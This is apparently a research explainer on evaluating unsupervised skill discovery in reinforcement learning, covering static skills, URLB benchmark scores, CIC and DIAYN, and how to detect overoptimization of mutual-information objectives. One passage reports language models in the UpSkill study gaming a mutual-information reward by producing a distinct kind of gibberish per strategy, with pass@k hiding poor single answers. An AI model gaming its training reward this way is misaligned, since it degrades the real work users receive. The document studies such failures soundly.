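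A strong controller can also hide the fact that skills are static. If it can change the code at every step, it may be able to move the robot by switching quickly between poses. Rho and colleagues' air hockey arm hits the puck this way. The controller learns this movement from the task reward, so the movement isn't evidence that the skills themselves are dynamic.

Holding each skill for 25 or 50 steps makes this harder, which is a good reason to keep Park and colleagues' intervals. The evaluator can also repeat the test with one skill per episode. If the agent then fails at a task that should need only a single direction, much of its earlier success probably came from the controller switching between skills.

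A more direct control is to train the same controller on an untrained skill policy, with the same interval and number of training steps. The number of steps has to match because a controller that trains for longer can compensate for worse skills.

### A similar test for language models

*UpSkill* applies the same idea to language models, where a skill is a way of answering a question. The prompt begins with a strategy number from 1 to 5, which serves as the code z. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the mutual information reward is

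r = Σ log [ p(y_t | x, z, earlier tokens) / p(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

The denominator is the answer's average probability under the model across all five strategies, so an answer scores well if it is much more likely under its own strategy than on average. In the main experiments, the model also received a reward for correct answers.

The test resembles trying every skill and keeping the best. The model answers each question once with each strategy, and pass@k is the fraction of questions where at least one of the k answers is correct. Pass@1 is the chance that a randomly chosen strategy succeeds.

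Variety can raise pass@k without raising pass@1. If two strategies each have a 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, their average success rate is still 50%, but at least one succeeds 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% of the time.

*UpSkill* also proves that higher mutual information raises a lower bound on the gain in pass@k. But the proof assumes that whenever a strategy's answers differ from the original model's, its chance of success also differs by at least a proportional amount. This assumption excludes strategies that use different words but solve exactly the same problems, which are the equivalent of static skills.

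In the main test, the researchers trained three open-weight models on 2,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested them on 500 others. The table gives pass@5. Where there were several runs with the correctness reward, it shows the best one.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness and mutual information | Mutual information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% | 91.2% |
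| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% | 62.0% |

The Qwen result is encouraging, especially because mutual information helped even without a reward for correct answers. Adding mutual information to the correctness reward helped Llama solve only four more problems out of 500, and the R1 model got much worse.

The comparison also somewhat favours the method, because the researchers did not evaluate runs whose training had clearly collapsed. They report that a common cause was the model maximizing mutual information by producing a different kind of "gibberish" for each strategy. The mutual information reward can be a poor guide to accuracy. Two Llama runs with the same weight on mutual information but different learning rates had average mutual information rewards of 6.33 and 6.35 over the last 100 training steps, but the first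 answered 67.3% of problems correctly and the second only 1.0%.

Pass@k can hide weak strategies too, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct. In a small arithmetic task, a model trained only for correctness reached 79.3% on both pass@1 and pass@5. Adding the mutual information reward raised pass@5 to 89.7% but cut pass@1 to 39.0%. The added reward is useful if a program can check all five answers, but it makes results worse for a user who sees only one.

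## Finetuning the agent on new tasks

Finetuning loads the agent's pretrained networks and continues training them on a task reward, whereas goal tests and controllers keep the skill policy's weights fixed. Finetuning also works for agents without skill codes, so it can compare skill discovery with any other kind of pretraining. But the final score depends on what the agent learned in both pretraining and finetuning, and static skills can do surprisingly well.

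### How URLB works

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) has three simulated robots with four tasks each:

| Robot | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Walker, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane | Stand, walk, run, flip |
| Quadruped, a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions | Stand, walk, run, jump |
| Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper | Reach the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right |

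Laskin and colleagues fixed the procedure so that results from different methods would be comparable:

1. Pretrain the agent for 2 million steps without a task reward, saving a copy after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps.
2. For each task, load a saved copy and empty its store of past experience.
3. Train it on the task reward for 100,000 steps.
4. Divide its score by that of an "expert", which is the same learning algorithm trained from scratch on that task for 2 million steps.
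5. Repeat with ten seeds.

The baseline is an agent trained on the task for 100,000 steps from random initialization. The benchmark counts as solved when a pretrained agent matches the expert, which had 20 times as much training on the task.

Each task has two versions, one that gives the agent the robot's state and one that gives it camera images. With states, the agent has a nearly ideal description of its situation, so the score mostly reflects the behaviour it has learned. With images, it must also learn to interpret what it sees.

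URLB came with eight pretraining methods in three families. All eight use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the pretraining reward:

- **Knowledge-based** methods (ICM, RND and Disagreement) reward the agent for reaching states that its models predict badly or disagree about.
- **Data-based** methods (APT and ProtoRL) reward it for visiting varied states.
- **Skill-based** methods (DIAYN, SMM and APS) reward a link between skill codes and states. APS also includes APT's reward for varied states.

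URLB's DIAYN draws a new code every 50 steps, whereas METRA holds each code for a whole episode. A robot in a 1,000-step episode therefore goes through 20 codes. Its position depends partly on earlier codes, but it can change its posture within a few steps. This may make static skills more likely, because posture is a more reliable clue to the current code than position. URLB does not compare different intervals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

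### What the first results showed

No method solved the benchmark. After 2 million pretraining steps, the best reached 40–70% of the expert's score. When agents learned from states, random initialization was competitive with most pretraining methods. It did much worse when they learned from images, so pretraining helped more there, although most pretrained agents also scored 20–50% lower than they did from states.

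Longer pretraining often failed to improve the finetuned score. Laskin and colleagues plotted this score against the length of pretraining for each family of methods, robot and type of input (3 × 3 × 2 = 18 curves). In nine of the curves, the score stayed flat or fell. They consider this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods, since pretraining is supposed to be the part that anyone can easily extend.

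They also report that skill-based methods lagged behind the other two families and did not have the best average score on any task. That cannot be true of the shortest pretraining, 100,000 steps, after which APS had the best average from states on eight of the twelve tasks, including all four Quadruped tasks. On Quadruped Walk it scored 664, and the next best method scored 265. An evaluator who looked only at the first checkpoint would therefore rank APS far higher than one who looked only at the last.

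The type of input can change the ranking just as much. APT was one of the two leading methods with state inputs, but with image inputs it scored only 28 on Walker Flip after 2 million pretraining steps, compared with 81 for random initialization.

### How DIAYN's scores changed with pretraining

The table shows DIAYN's scores after finetuning from states, for the shortest and longest pretraining. The 100,000-step scores come from *URLB*. The 2-million-step scores come from *CIC*, for which Laskin and colleagues reran DIAYN with URLB's code.

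| Task | Random initialization | DIAYN, 100,000 steps | DIAYN, 2 million steps | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Flip | 538 | 352 | 319 | 799 |
| Walker Run | 325 | 259 | 158 | 796 |
| Walker Stand | 899 | 784 | 695 | 984 |
| Walker Walk | 748 | 584 | 498 | 971 |
| Quadruped Jump | 236 | 267 | 660 | 888 |
| Quadruped Run | 157 | 179 | 433 | 888 |
| Quadruped Stand | 392 | 350 | 851 | 920 |
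| Quadruped Walk | 229 | 193 | 576 | 866 |
| Jaco bottom left | 72 | 64 | 39 | 193 |
| Jaco bottom right | 117 | 44 | 38 | 203 |
| Jaco top left | 116 | 26 | 19 | 191 |
| Jaco top right | 94 | 59 | 28 | 223 |

With longer pretraining, DIAYN fell further below random initialization on Walker and Jaco but rose far above it on Quadruped. Its average score fell from 54% to 45% of the expert's on Walker and from 24% to 15% on Jaco, but rose from 28% to 71% on Quadruped. The average over all twelve tasks rose from 35% to 44%, so someone who saw only that figure would think longer pretraining had helped in general.

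Some of the individual changes could be noise. The score on Walker Flip fell by 33 points, but the two averages have standard errors of 22 and 17. The fall on Walker Run is much clearer, at 101 points with standard errors of 26 and 8.

The decline on Jaco also appears in the original benchmark runs. Laskin and colleagues report DIAYN scores of 31 on bottom right, 11 on top left and 19 on top right after 2 million steps. The top left score fell from 26 to 11 within the same set of experiments, while random initialization scored 116 on that task.

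The size of the rise on Quadruped is less certain because the two papers' results sometimes differ. After 2 million steps, Disagreement averaged 721 on Quadruped Walk in *URLB* but 293 in *CIC*. Such differences are less likely to explain DIAYN's advantage over random initialization, because DIAYN scored more than twice as high on all four Quadruped tasks.

That advantage is a problem for using URLB to detect collapse. DIAYN's Quadruped skills were static poses, yet it beat CIC, whose skills keep moving, on Quadruped Stand (851 to 761) and Quadruped Jump (660 to 595). Their averages across the four tasks were almost equal. Perhaps one of DIAYN's poses was upright. An agent that can already hold itself up has learned most of what standing requires, and has a head start on jumping and walking.

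### Why a low score may have other causes

Finetuning in URLB carries over the pretrained policy network, also called the actor, and the critic network, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given state and action. During pretraining, DIAYN's critic learns to predict rewards from the discriminator. When the task reward replaces the discriminator's rewards, the critic's predictions are wrong in scale and content, and they can mislead the policy until the critic has relearned.

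Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, tested which networks are worth keeping. Their agents learned from images and also had a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. Averaged over their pretraining methods, they found:

- Keeping the world model gave the largest improvement.
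- Keeping the critic consistently made results worse.
- Keeping the policy helped slightly on Walker and a lot on Quadruped, but did harm on Jaco.

Rajeswar and colleagues attribute the harm on Jaco to its sparse reward, which the arm receives only near the target. Pretrained exploration policies often move the arm far from its starting position, where it is less likely to find the target. They tested this explanation by varying the size of the rewarded area. The smaller the area, the more the pretrained policy hurt performance compared with a random one.

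DIAYN's results in URLB also improved on Quadruped and got worse on Jaco, but the algorithms differ enough that the causes may differ too. An arm that holds a fixed pose would also have trouble finding the target, so DIAYN's low Jaco scores could come from static skills, a misleading critic or both. A falling URLB score alone does not establish a collapse, let alone overoptimization.

### How one good skill can hide the others

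A skill-based agent needs a skill to start from when it is finetuned. URLB sets aside the first 4,000 of the agent's 100,000 steps, or about four episodes, for choosing one. The agent tries several skill codes, keeps the one that earns the most task reward, and trains with it for the remaining 96,000 steps.

Suppose DIAYN has learned 16 skills, and the robot lies on the ground in 15 of them and stands up in the other. If the selection finds the standing skill, the agent can score as well as one with 16 useful skills. An agent with 16 copies of the standing skill might score even higher, because the selection could not pick a bad one. Each robot has only four tasks, so at most four of a pretrained agent's 16 codes can be chosen for finetuning, and the benchmark gives no direct information about the rest.

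CIC's search covers an even smaller part of its skill set. Its codes have 64 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the search tries only codes whose coordinates are all equal, from all 0 to all 1 in steps of 0.1. During pretraining, CIC draws every coordinate independently, so the policy almost never sees codes like these. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is not optimal, but found that it worked best of the strategies they tried with so few steps. On Quadruped Stand and Run, they also found that the choice of code substantially affected the score before finetuning. The policy was therefore responding to its code, but a handful of codes on one line cannot show how varied the whole set is.

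Finetuning then changes the policy's weights, and this alone can produce a high score. On Walker Stand, an agent finetuned from random initialization reached 91% of the expert's score, so if a pretrained agent reaches 90% there, its skills may have contributed nothing. Quadruped Run is a better test because random initialization reached only 18%.

Rajeswar and colleagues also measured how much their agents gained from finetuning. They gave some agents a model of the task reward in advance and had them plan with the pretrained world model, without further training. These agents generally performed poorly, but the same kind of agent did much better after 100,000 steps of finetuning, so an agent can score well after finetuning even if it performed poorly before.

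An evaluator can expose much of this by measuring the agent at three points, as Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, did:

| When to measure | What a high score shows |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning, with randomly drawn skills | Many of the skills are useful for the task |
| Before finetuning, with the best skill found in 4,000 steps | At least one skill is useful for the task |
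| After finetuning | The agent can learn the task quickly from its pretrained networks |

In the example with one standing skill and 15 that lie down, the first score on a standing task would be low and the second would be high. If all 16 skills stood up in the same way, both scores would be high, so an evaluator needs a separate test for duplicates.

Hussonnois and colleagues used these measurements to test SRSD, a method that learns from labels such as "running" or "irrelevant" that a person gives to clips of the agent's behaviour. They tested it on four robots, including Walker and Quadruped, with four tasks each and five seeds. After finetuning, SRSD outperformed every method they compared it with. Before finetuning, its advantage over HaSD, an earlier method that learns from human preferences, was too small to be certain.

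These results provide little evidence about skill discovery without a task reward. In the main experiments, a program simulated the human labels using the rewards of the test tasks, so the agent received information about those tasks during pretraining. The main measure, the probability that SRSD beats another method on a randomly chosen task, also ignores how large each win is.

### CIC's results and the interquartile mean

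CIC was the first skill-based method to lead URLB. Laskin and colleagues compared it with the benchmark's eight original methods, using state observations, after 2 million pretraining steps. Their main measure was the interquartile mean. To calculate it, they pooled each method's 120 runs (12 tasks × 10 seeds), dropped the 30 lowest and 30 highest normalized scores, and averaged the remaining 60.

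The table compares this measure with the ordinary mean and the averages for each robot, calculated from the published task scores. A score of 1 equals the expert's score.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| APT | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ProtoRL | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| APS | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
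| DIAYN | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| SMM | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Random initialization | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Not reported |

CIC's interquartile mean was 79% higher than that of APS, the next best skill-based method, and 18% higher than that of ProtoRL. CIC was the only method that did well on all three robots. All three older skill-based methods had a lower mean than random initialization.

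The interquartile mean can hide failure on whole tasks as well as in single seeds. Suppose a method scores 0.8 in every run on nine tasks and 0 in every run on the other three. Its mean is 0.6, but its interquartile mean is 0.8 because the 30 failed runs are the lowest quarter, which the calculation drops. A method could fail completely on three of Jaco's four tasks without changing its headline score.

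The interquartile mean can also drop a method's successes. SMM did well on Walker and badly elsewhere, and its interquartile mean of 0.25 is well below its mean of 0.35. A large gap between the two suggests uneven results, but the gap can be small even when results are uneven. DIAYN's differ by only 0.04, although it scored 0.71 on Quadruped and 0.15 on Jaco. Separate averages for each robot are easy to report and would make the unevenness obvious.

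### Does CIC's score come from its skills?

CIC trains two encoders, one for skill codes and one for transitions (pairs of consecutive states). They learn to give a transition and the code that produced it similar embeddings, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. The policy's reward then depends on how far the embedding h of its latest transition lies from the k most similar transitions in a sample of past experience:

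r ∝ (1/k) Σ log ‖h − hᵢ‖

This is an estimate of entropy, so the agent gets more reward for transitions unlike those it has already made. The skill code does not appear in the formula and affects the reward only through the training of the encoder that produces h.

Laskin and colleagues chose this reward after testing it against three versions that added a term for the code. They used the eight Walker and Quadruped tasks, with three seeds. These are the normalized scores after finetuning:

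| Term added to the entropy reward | Walker | Quadruped | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminator's score | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Similarity between transition and code | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| The discriminator's uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Explicitly rewarding recognisable skills reduced the mean from 0.78 to 0.62. Almost all of the loss came from Quadruped, and three seeds are too few to read much into the small differences on Walker. The best version therefore gave the policy no direct reward for making its codes distinguishable. This is strong evidence that an agent can score highly on URLB without optimizing the skill part of the mutual information objective, at least in the policy's reward.

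The codes still affect the embedding. When Laskin and colleagues kept the entropy reward but stopped training the encoders to match transitions with codes, the policy collapsed on Quadruped Stand. They suggest that this training groups similar behaviours together, so the agent gains little from repeating a behaviour with slight changes. If so, the codes improve exploration by improving the measure of novelty, even if no one later uses the skills.

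Comparing CIC with APT gives a rough estimate of how much skills could have contributed. Laskin and colleagues describe CIC as effectively an APT agent with skill codes and a contrastive discriminator. APT, which has no skills, had an interquartile mean of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for CIC. The difference of 0.12 includes the effects of the new embedding, giving the policy a code, and choosing a good code before finetuning. A more informative comparison would be to train CIC's encoders as usual, but hide the code from the policy during finetuning and skip code selection. If the score barely changed, that would suggest the skills themselves contributed little.

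Laskin and colleagues have some evidence that a larger code space helps. Before finetuning, CIC performed best with 64-dimensional codes and poorly with fewer than ten dimensions. But the test measured task reward, so it does not show that the larger space contained more distinct skills.

### What near-optimal scores mean for the benchmark

Rajeswar and colleagues came close to solving the image-based version of URLB, with an average of 93.59%. Their agent, which has no skill codes, pretrains a world model while seeking out transitions that are surprising under the model. During finetuning, it keeps the world model and discards the critic. It keeps the policy for Walker and Quadruped but starts a new one for Jaco. It then uses the world model to simulate action sequences and favours those with the highest predicted reward.

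| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2, a world-model agent with no pretraining | 28.2% |
| Disagreement, the best of URLB's original methods from images | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore, which combines Disagreement with a world model | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore, choosing which networks to keep | 83.1% |
| Plan2Explore, also planning with the world model | 88.9% |
| Full method, with a different exploration reward | 93.6% |

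Adding a world model to Disagreement nearly doubled its score, a larger gain than any later step produced. Rajeswar and colleagues compared their agent with a DreamerV2 agent trained for 2 million steps on each task, rather than with URLB's own expert. The choice makes little difference, because URLB's expert scores would give an average of about 95%.

The agent still scored below the fully trained DreamerV2 on some tasks, with 642 against 904 on Quadruped Run and 596 against 724 on Walker Run. Scores above 100% on other tasks, such as Walker Flip, offset these shortfalls in the average.

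The world-model results also complicate the finding that longer pretraining often fails to help. With a pretrained world model, all three families of methods improved overall with longer pretraining. The full method kept improving beyond 2 million steps, especially up to 4 million. URLB's original curves may therefore depend as much on what its agents carried into finetuning as on the pretraining objectives.

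The Jaco results are another reason not to equate good scores with good skills. When Rajeswar and colleagues combined each method with a world model, skill-based methods did better on Jaco than knowledge-based and data-based ones, but so did an agent that took random actions throughout pretraining. Random actions are not a useful set of skills, but they tend to keep the arm near its starting position, which is usually closer to the target, and they may produce the data needed to train the world model. Static skills could help in the same way.

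Rajeswar and colleagues warn that URLB's environments are almost identical in pretraining and finetuning, which makes it easier for an agent with a world model to do well. They tested their method on harder versions of Walker Walk and Quadruped Walk, with delayed actions and rewards, noisy movements and legs of different lengths. The agent pretrained on the normal robot and finetuned on the altered one. Pretraining beat 100,000 steps of training from scratch at all three levels of difficulty. It clearly beat pretraining on random actions at the "easy" and "medium" levels, but not at "hard".

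Researchers have continued to use URLB since then. In *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Ying and colleagues report new best results on it. Their method uses a diffusion model to estimate which states the agent has rarely visited, and rewards the agent for visiting them. Like the method of Rajeswar and colleagues, it aims to improve exploration. Researchers can still use URLB to compare how quickly pretrained agents learn new tasks, although the best scores on the image-based version leave little room for improvement. To test a skill set with it, an evaluator would also have to take the two measurements before finetuning, and ideally change the robot or its surroundings between pretraining and the test.

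## Deciding whether a collapse is overoptimization

A collapse counts as overoptimization only if the mutual information estimate keeps rising while a measure from outside the objective, such as policy coverage or success on goals, first improves and then gets worse. URLB's falling scores cannot establish this because they show only the outside measure. For example, DIAYN's scores on Walker and Jaco fell with longer pretraining, but if its mutual information estimate fell over the same steps, the training went badly and the objective was not overoptimized.

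### The expected curve

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern with ordinary reward functions. They generated small environments with a finite number of states, such as grids and trees. For each one they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies of varying accuracy. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true reward, scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Their measure of the damage is

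drop = (highest true reward at any strength) − (true reward at full strength)

They found a drop in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often skill discovery overoptimizes. An evaluator of skills also has to check separately that the measure improved at first, because a measure that falls from the start also shows a drop.

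Their explanation is geometric. In a small example, an agent divides its time between three rooms. The proxy reward per step is 5 in room A, 4 in room B and 0 in room C, while the true reward is 4 in A, 5 in B and 0 in C.

| Stage | Time in A, B, C | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Agent has stopped visiting C | 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| Fully optimized | 1, 0, 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

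At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to spend less time in room C, which also raises the true reward. Once the agent spends no time in C, it can raise the proxy only by swapping time in B for time in A, and the true reward falls. In general, the possible divisions of time form a shape with flat sides. Optimization reaches one of these sides and then moves along it, sometimes in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gains less and less per unit of movement along this path, which is why drops in the true reward become more likely late in optimization.

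This argument holds only if the reward is linear in the time spent in each state, and mutual information is not. Suppose two skills start by splitting their time equally between two rooms, and each then shifts towards a different room. Halfway through the shift, when each skill spends 75% of its time in its own room, the mutual information is 0.19 bits. The second half adds the other 0.81 bits. Because the gains grow along this path, the reason for expecting a late decline does not apply here. DIAYN's reward also changes whenever the discriminator learns. Karwowski and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to look for the curve in skill discovery, but only weak evidence that it will appear.

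Their remedy does not apply directly to skill discovery either. They stop training early, using a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. This prevented every drop in their tests, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Mutual information has no fixed reward vector from which to measure such an angle. A skill-discovery researcher could instead keep the checkpoint with the best outside score, then report its performance on tasks that were not used to select it.

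A curve that levels off should be judged differently from one that falls. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimization is useless and "strong" when it does harm. They model a measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and select for increasingly high values of the measure. With a bounded goal and exponentially distributed errors, the goal stops improving but does not fall. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, stricter selection can make the goal worse. The independence assumption is doubtful for skills, because standing still makes a skill's code easier to recover, which raises the scores of the skills that cover least. The distinction is still useful. If coverage levels off while mutual information keeps rising, the extra training is wasted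 but has not overoptimized the skills.

### An experiment that could detect it

The main quantity to vary is the number of training steps, because each run then includes both early and late skills to compare. Checkpoints should be closely spaced near the beginning. URLB's earliest checkpoint is at 100,000 steps, so it would miss a peak before then.

Two further quantities need separate runs:

- **The number of skills.** More codes raise the log N ceiling and leave more room for optimization. They also leave less training for each code, so the evaluator should try both the same total training and the same training per code.
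- **The size of the discriminator.** A larger discriminator may detect smaller differences between states, so the agent could earn the same reward by moving less. If overoptimization works this way, a larger discriminator should raise mutual information and lower the distance travelled. Laskin and colleagues expected better discriminators to improve exploration, so this test would separate the two views.

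At each checkpoint the evaluator should save the training reward, a fresh classifier's estimate of mutual information, displacement, policy coverage, zero-shot success on goals outside the success radius, and a controller's score with the skills frozen. The fresh classifier should have the same size and amount of data every time, because otherwise the estimate could rise when the classifier improves but the skills stay the same. Finetuning from each checkpoint is worth adding, but not as the only outside measure.

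| Mutual information | Outside measures | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Improve, then fall | Overoptimization |
| Rises | Improve, then level off | Wasted optimization |
| Rises | Never improve | A poor proxy from the start |
| Rises | Keep improving | No overoptimization in the range tested |
| Stays well below its ceiling | Stay low | A stuck optimizer |
| Falls | Fall | Unstable training |

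The first pattern is most convincing when several outside measures fall together. If only x-y coverage falls, the skills might have become slower and more precise, which a goal test could show.

Noise can produce a fake peak. If an outside score has a true value of 50 at all 20 checkpoints and independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the 20 measurements will average about 59. Comparing that with the last checkpoint would suggest a fall of about 9 points even though nothing changed. To avoid this, the evaluator can use half the seeds to choose the peak checkpoint and the other half to measure the fall. The evaluator can also check each seed's curve, because seeds that peak at different times can average out to a plateau.

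### What published studies have recorded

No published study seems to test for the full pattern in simulated robots. The closest work on skill discovery is *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, by Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, which used Atari games. They plotted the effective number of skills during training, together with the task reward of an agent that switches randomly between its skills. For some games they also counted the different positions the agent visited per episode, a number that can fall during training. These are the right kinds of curves, but they used them to compare methods and did not test whether usefulness peaked while the number of skills kept rising. An agent that switches at random could also score badly despite having one excellent skill.

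*UpSkill* measures both the mutual information reward used in training and the performance of language models. The researchers saved the model every 100 steps during 2,000 steps of training and saw the reward jump suddenly. In the two cases where they evaluated checkpoints around the jump, the jump accounted for more than 60% of the total improvement in performance. The reward and performance rose together over that stretch, which is evidence against overoptimization there.

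The runs trained on the mutual information reward alone are more suggestive. Training often collapsed within the 2,000 steps, yet pass@k had improved on two models, and the researchers think Llama's gain was small because its training collapsed so early. An improvement followed by a collapse is consistent with overoptimization. But these runs also lacked the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and confirming the pattern would require both curves through the collapse.

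### A stuck optimizer

Strouse and colleagues blame poor coverage on a flaw in how the agent explores. When a skill reaches a new state, the discriminator has no data from that state, so it will probably predict the code poorly. With 128 codes, a uniform prediction earns the agent no reward, while a familiar state that identifies the code perfectly earns 7 bits. The agent therefore loses reward by exploring, even if the new state would have identified its code perfectly after a little more training.

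Their remedy, called DISDAIN, trains several discriminators and rewards the agent where they disagree:

bonus = entropy of the average guess − average entropy of the guesses

If one discriminator gives two codes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, their average guess is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate guess has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The bonus is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both discriminators have learned that the two codes visit the state equally often, they agree on an even split and the bonus is zero, so the bonus rewards a lack of data but not an overlap between skills.

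The experiment used a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent could reach all but one cell within an episode, so at most 103 skills could each end in a different cell. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With the DISDAIN bonus, they learned roughly three times as many, and the best seeds learned about 90. The plotted results include only the top 10 of 20 seeds for each method, so they give little evidence of how reliable training is.

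These agents had underoptimized their objective. Their thirty skills correspond to 4.9 bits out of a possible 6.7, and raising the score also helped them reach more goals. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well as DISDAIN, which suggests that exploration was the main obstacle. But the discriminator saw only the cell where a skill ended, and there was no posture to vary, so the agent could add skills only by covering more cells. We therefore cannot use this result to predict what happens when a robot can earn the same score by varying its posture.

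The bonus also helped in more complex environments. DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills in 52 of 57 Atari games, and by more than five in 18 of them. A standard curiosity bonus gave no clear benefit. However, Kim and colleagues point out that the discriminators stop disagreeing about a region once any skill has explored it, so skills that arrive later get no bonus and may stay where they are.

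A newly trained classifier can help distinguish a stuck optimizer from overoptimization. If the classifier's information estimate is far below its ceiling, the optimizer is plausibly stuck. But if a robot's poses already earn nearly the maximum score, optimizing that score better would improve it very little. The penalty for exploring may still explain why the robot settled on poses, since many other sets of skills reach the same maximum.

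### Too few codes, or a poor estimator

Laskin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the estimators and small code spaces, not to the mutual information objective itself. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, also suggests that small code spaces may be a cause.

Larger code spaces can help by rewarding movement. For example, a robot that can hold 16 recognisable poses reaches the 4-bit ceiling for 16 codes without moving. If it could hold those poses in each of 100 places, it would have 1,600 distinguishable outcomes, worth 10.6 bits, so with enough codes it would get more reward by moving as well as posing.

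*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) supports this view theoretically by showing that, under certain assumptions, maximizing empowerment leads to policies that cover all the outcomes the agent can control. The analysis assumes that the discriminator recovers the true probability of each code and that the agent finds the best distribution over skills. Practical algorithms satisfy neither condition exactly, so static skills could come from the approximations.

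However, the robot might also find 1,600 poses in one place by making ever smaller changes to its joints. If the discriminator can tell these apart, they are also worth 10.6 bits. Increasing the number of codes would show which happens. If the robot begins to travel, the problem was probably too few codes. If it only finds poses that are closer together, the problem is the objective, at least with that discriminator and those state variables.

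CIC's success does not settle this. Its best version gave the policy no direct reward for distinguishable codes, so the success may not have come from a better estimate of mutual information.

### Networks that are hard to retrain

Long pretraining could also damage a network's ability to learn something new, whatever the pretraining objective. The finetuned score could then fall even if the skills were as good as before. URLB's checkpoint scores can't rule this out, but such damage can't fully explain how scores change with longer pretraining. DIAYN's scores on Quadruped rose with longer pretraining, so any damage to the networks there was smaller than the benefit.

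Frozen-skill tests avoid the problem because they don't retrain the skill policy. If goal reaching and coverage hold steady while finetuning gets worse, the weights are a more likely cause than the skills. The evaluator can check by training a newly initialized policy to copy the old one's behaviour, then finetuning both with new critics. If the copy learns the task much faster, the old weights were slowing the finetuning. If both learn slowly, the behaviour is the more likely cause.

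A second control would test whether further training on mutual information caused the fall. At the peak checkpoint, the evaluator makes two copies of the agent. One continues pretraining as before, while the other receives the same number of updates but trains only to reproduce its own behaviour at the peak. If both then finetune equally badly, the fall came from the extra updates rather than from the mutual information objective.

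### Whether perfect maximization would help with tasks

Under any of these rival causes, an agent with a perfect estimator and optimizer might still learn useful skills. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies this ideal case. It describes each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. As in Karwowski and colleagues' work, the achievable shares form a many-sided shape, and for any reward that depends only on the state, some corner is optimal.

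The skills that maximize mutual information provably all lie at corners of the set of achievable state distributions, so each is optimal for some reward. But there are too few of them to cover every reward. Apart from special cases with ties, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, and any additional codes duplicate existing skills. The number of corners can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 distinct skills for up to 1,048,576 corners.

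The shortage can produce overoptimization even without any estimation error. In the following example, an agent makes a single choice between three actions:

| Action | Chance of place 1 | Chance of place 2 | Chance of place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The agent has three equally likely codes. Each of its three tasks is to reach a different place, and it uses its best code for each task.

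| What the three codes do | Mutual information | Success at places 1, 2 and 3 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks an action at random | 0 bits | 43%, 43%, 13% | 33% |
| A, B and C | 0.31 bits | 80%, 80%, 20% | 60% |
| A, B and A again | 0.40 bits | 80%, 80%, 10% | 57% |

Replacing C with a duplicate of A raises the mutual information, because C's outcomes look too much like a mixture of the other two. It also removes the best way to reach place 3. If training passed through these three stages in order, the score would rise throughout while average success rose and then fell. The example proves this is possible, but not that it happens in real training.

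Eysenbach and colleagues also have a positive result, about the skills' average behaviour. Starting from this average minimizes the worst-case cost of adapting to an unknown reward:

cost = reward lost compared with the best policy + KL(adapted behaviour ‖ starting behaviour)

The second term penalizes the agent for changing how it divides its time. If the agent can reach three places at will, each skill would be to stay in one of them, and the best starting point would be to spend a third of the time in each. Switching from that starting point to staying in any one place has a KL penalty of log 3.

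This guarantee assumes that the agent can change its time shares directly. A real agent has to collect data and adjust network weights, and it may not know which changes would take it to a rewarding state. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model idealized for this reason. URLB's procedure also differs from the model because it picks one good code to finetune instead of starting from the average of all the skills.

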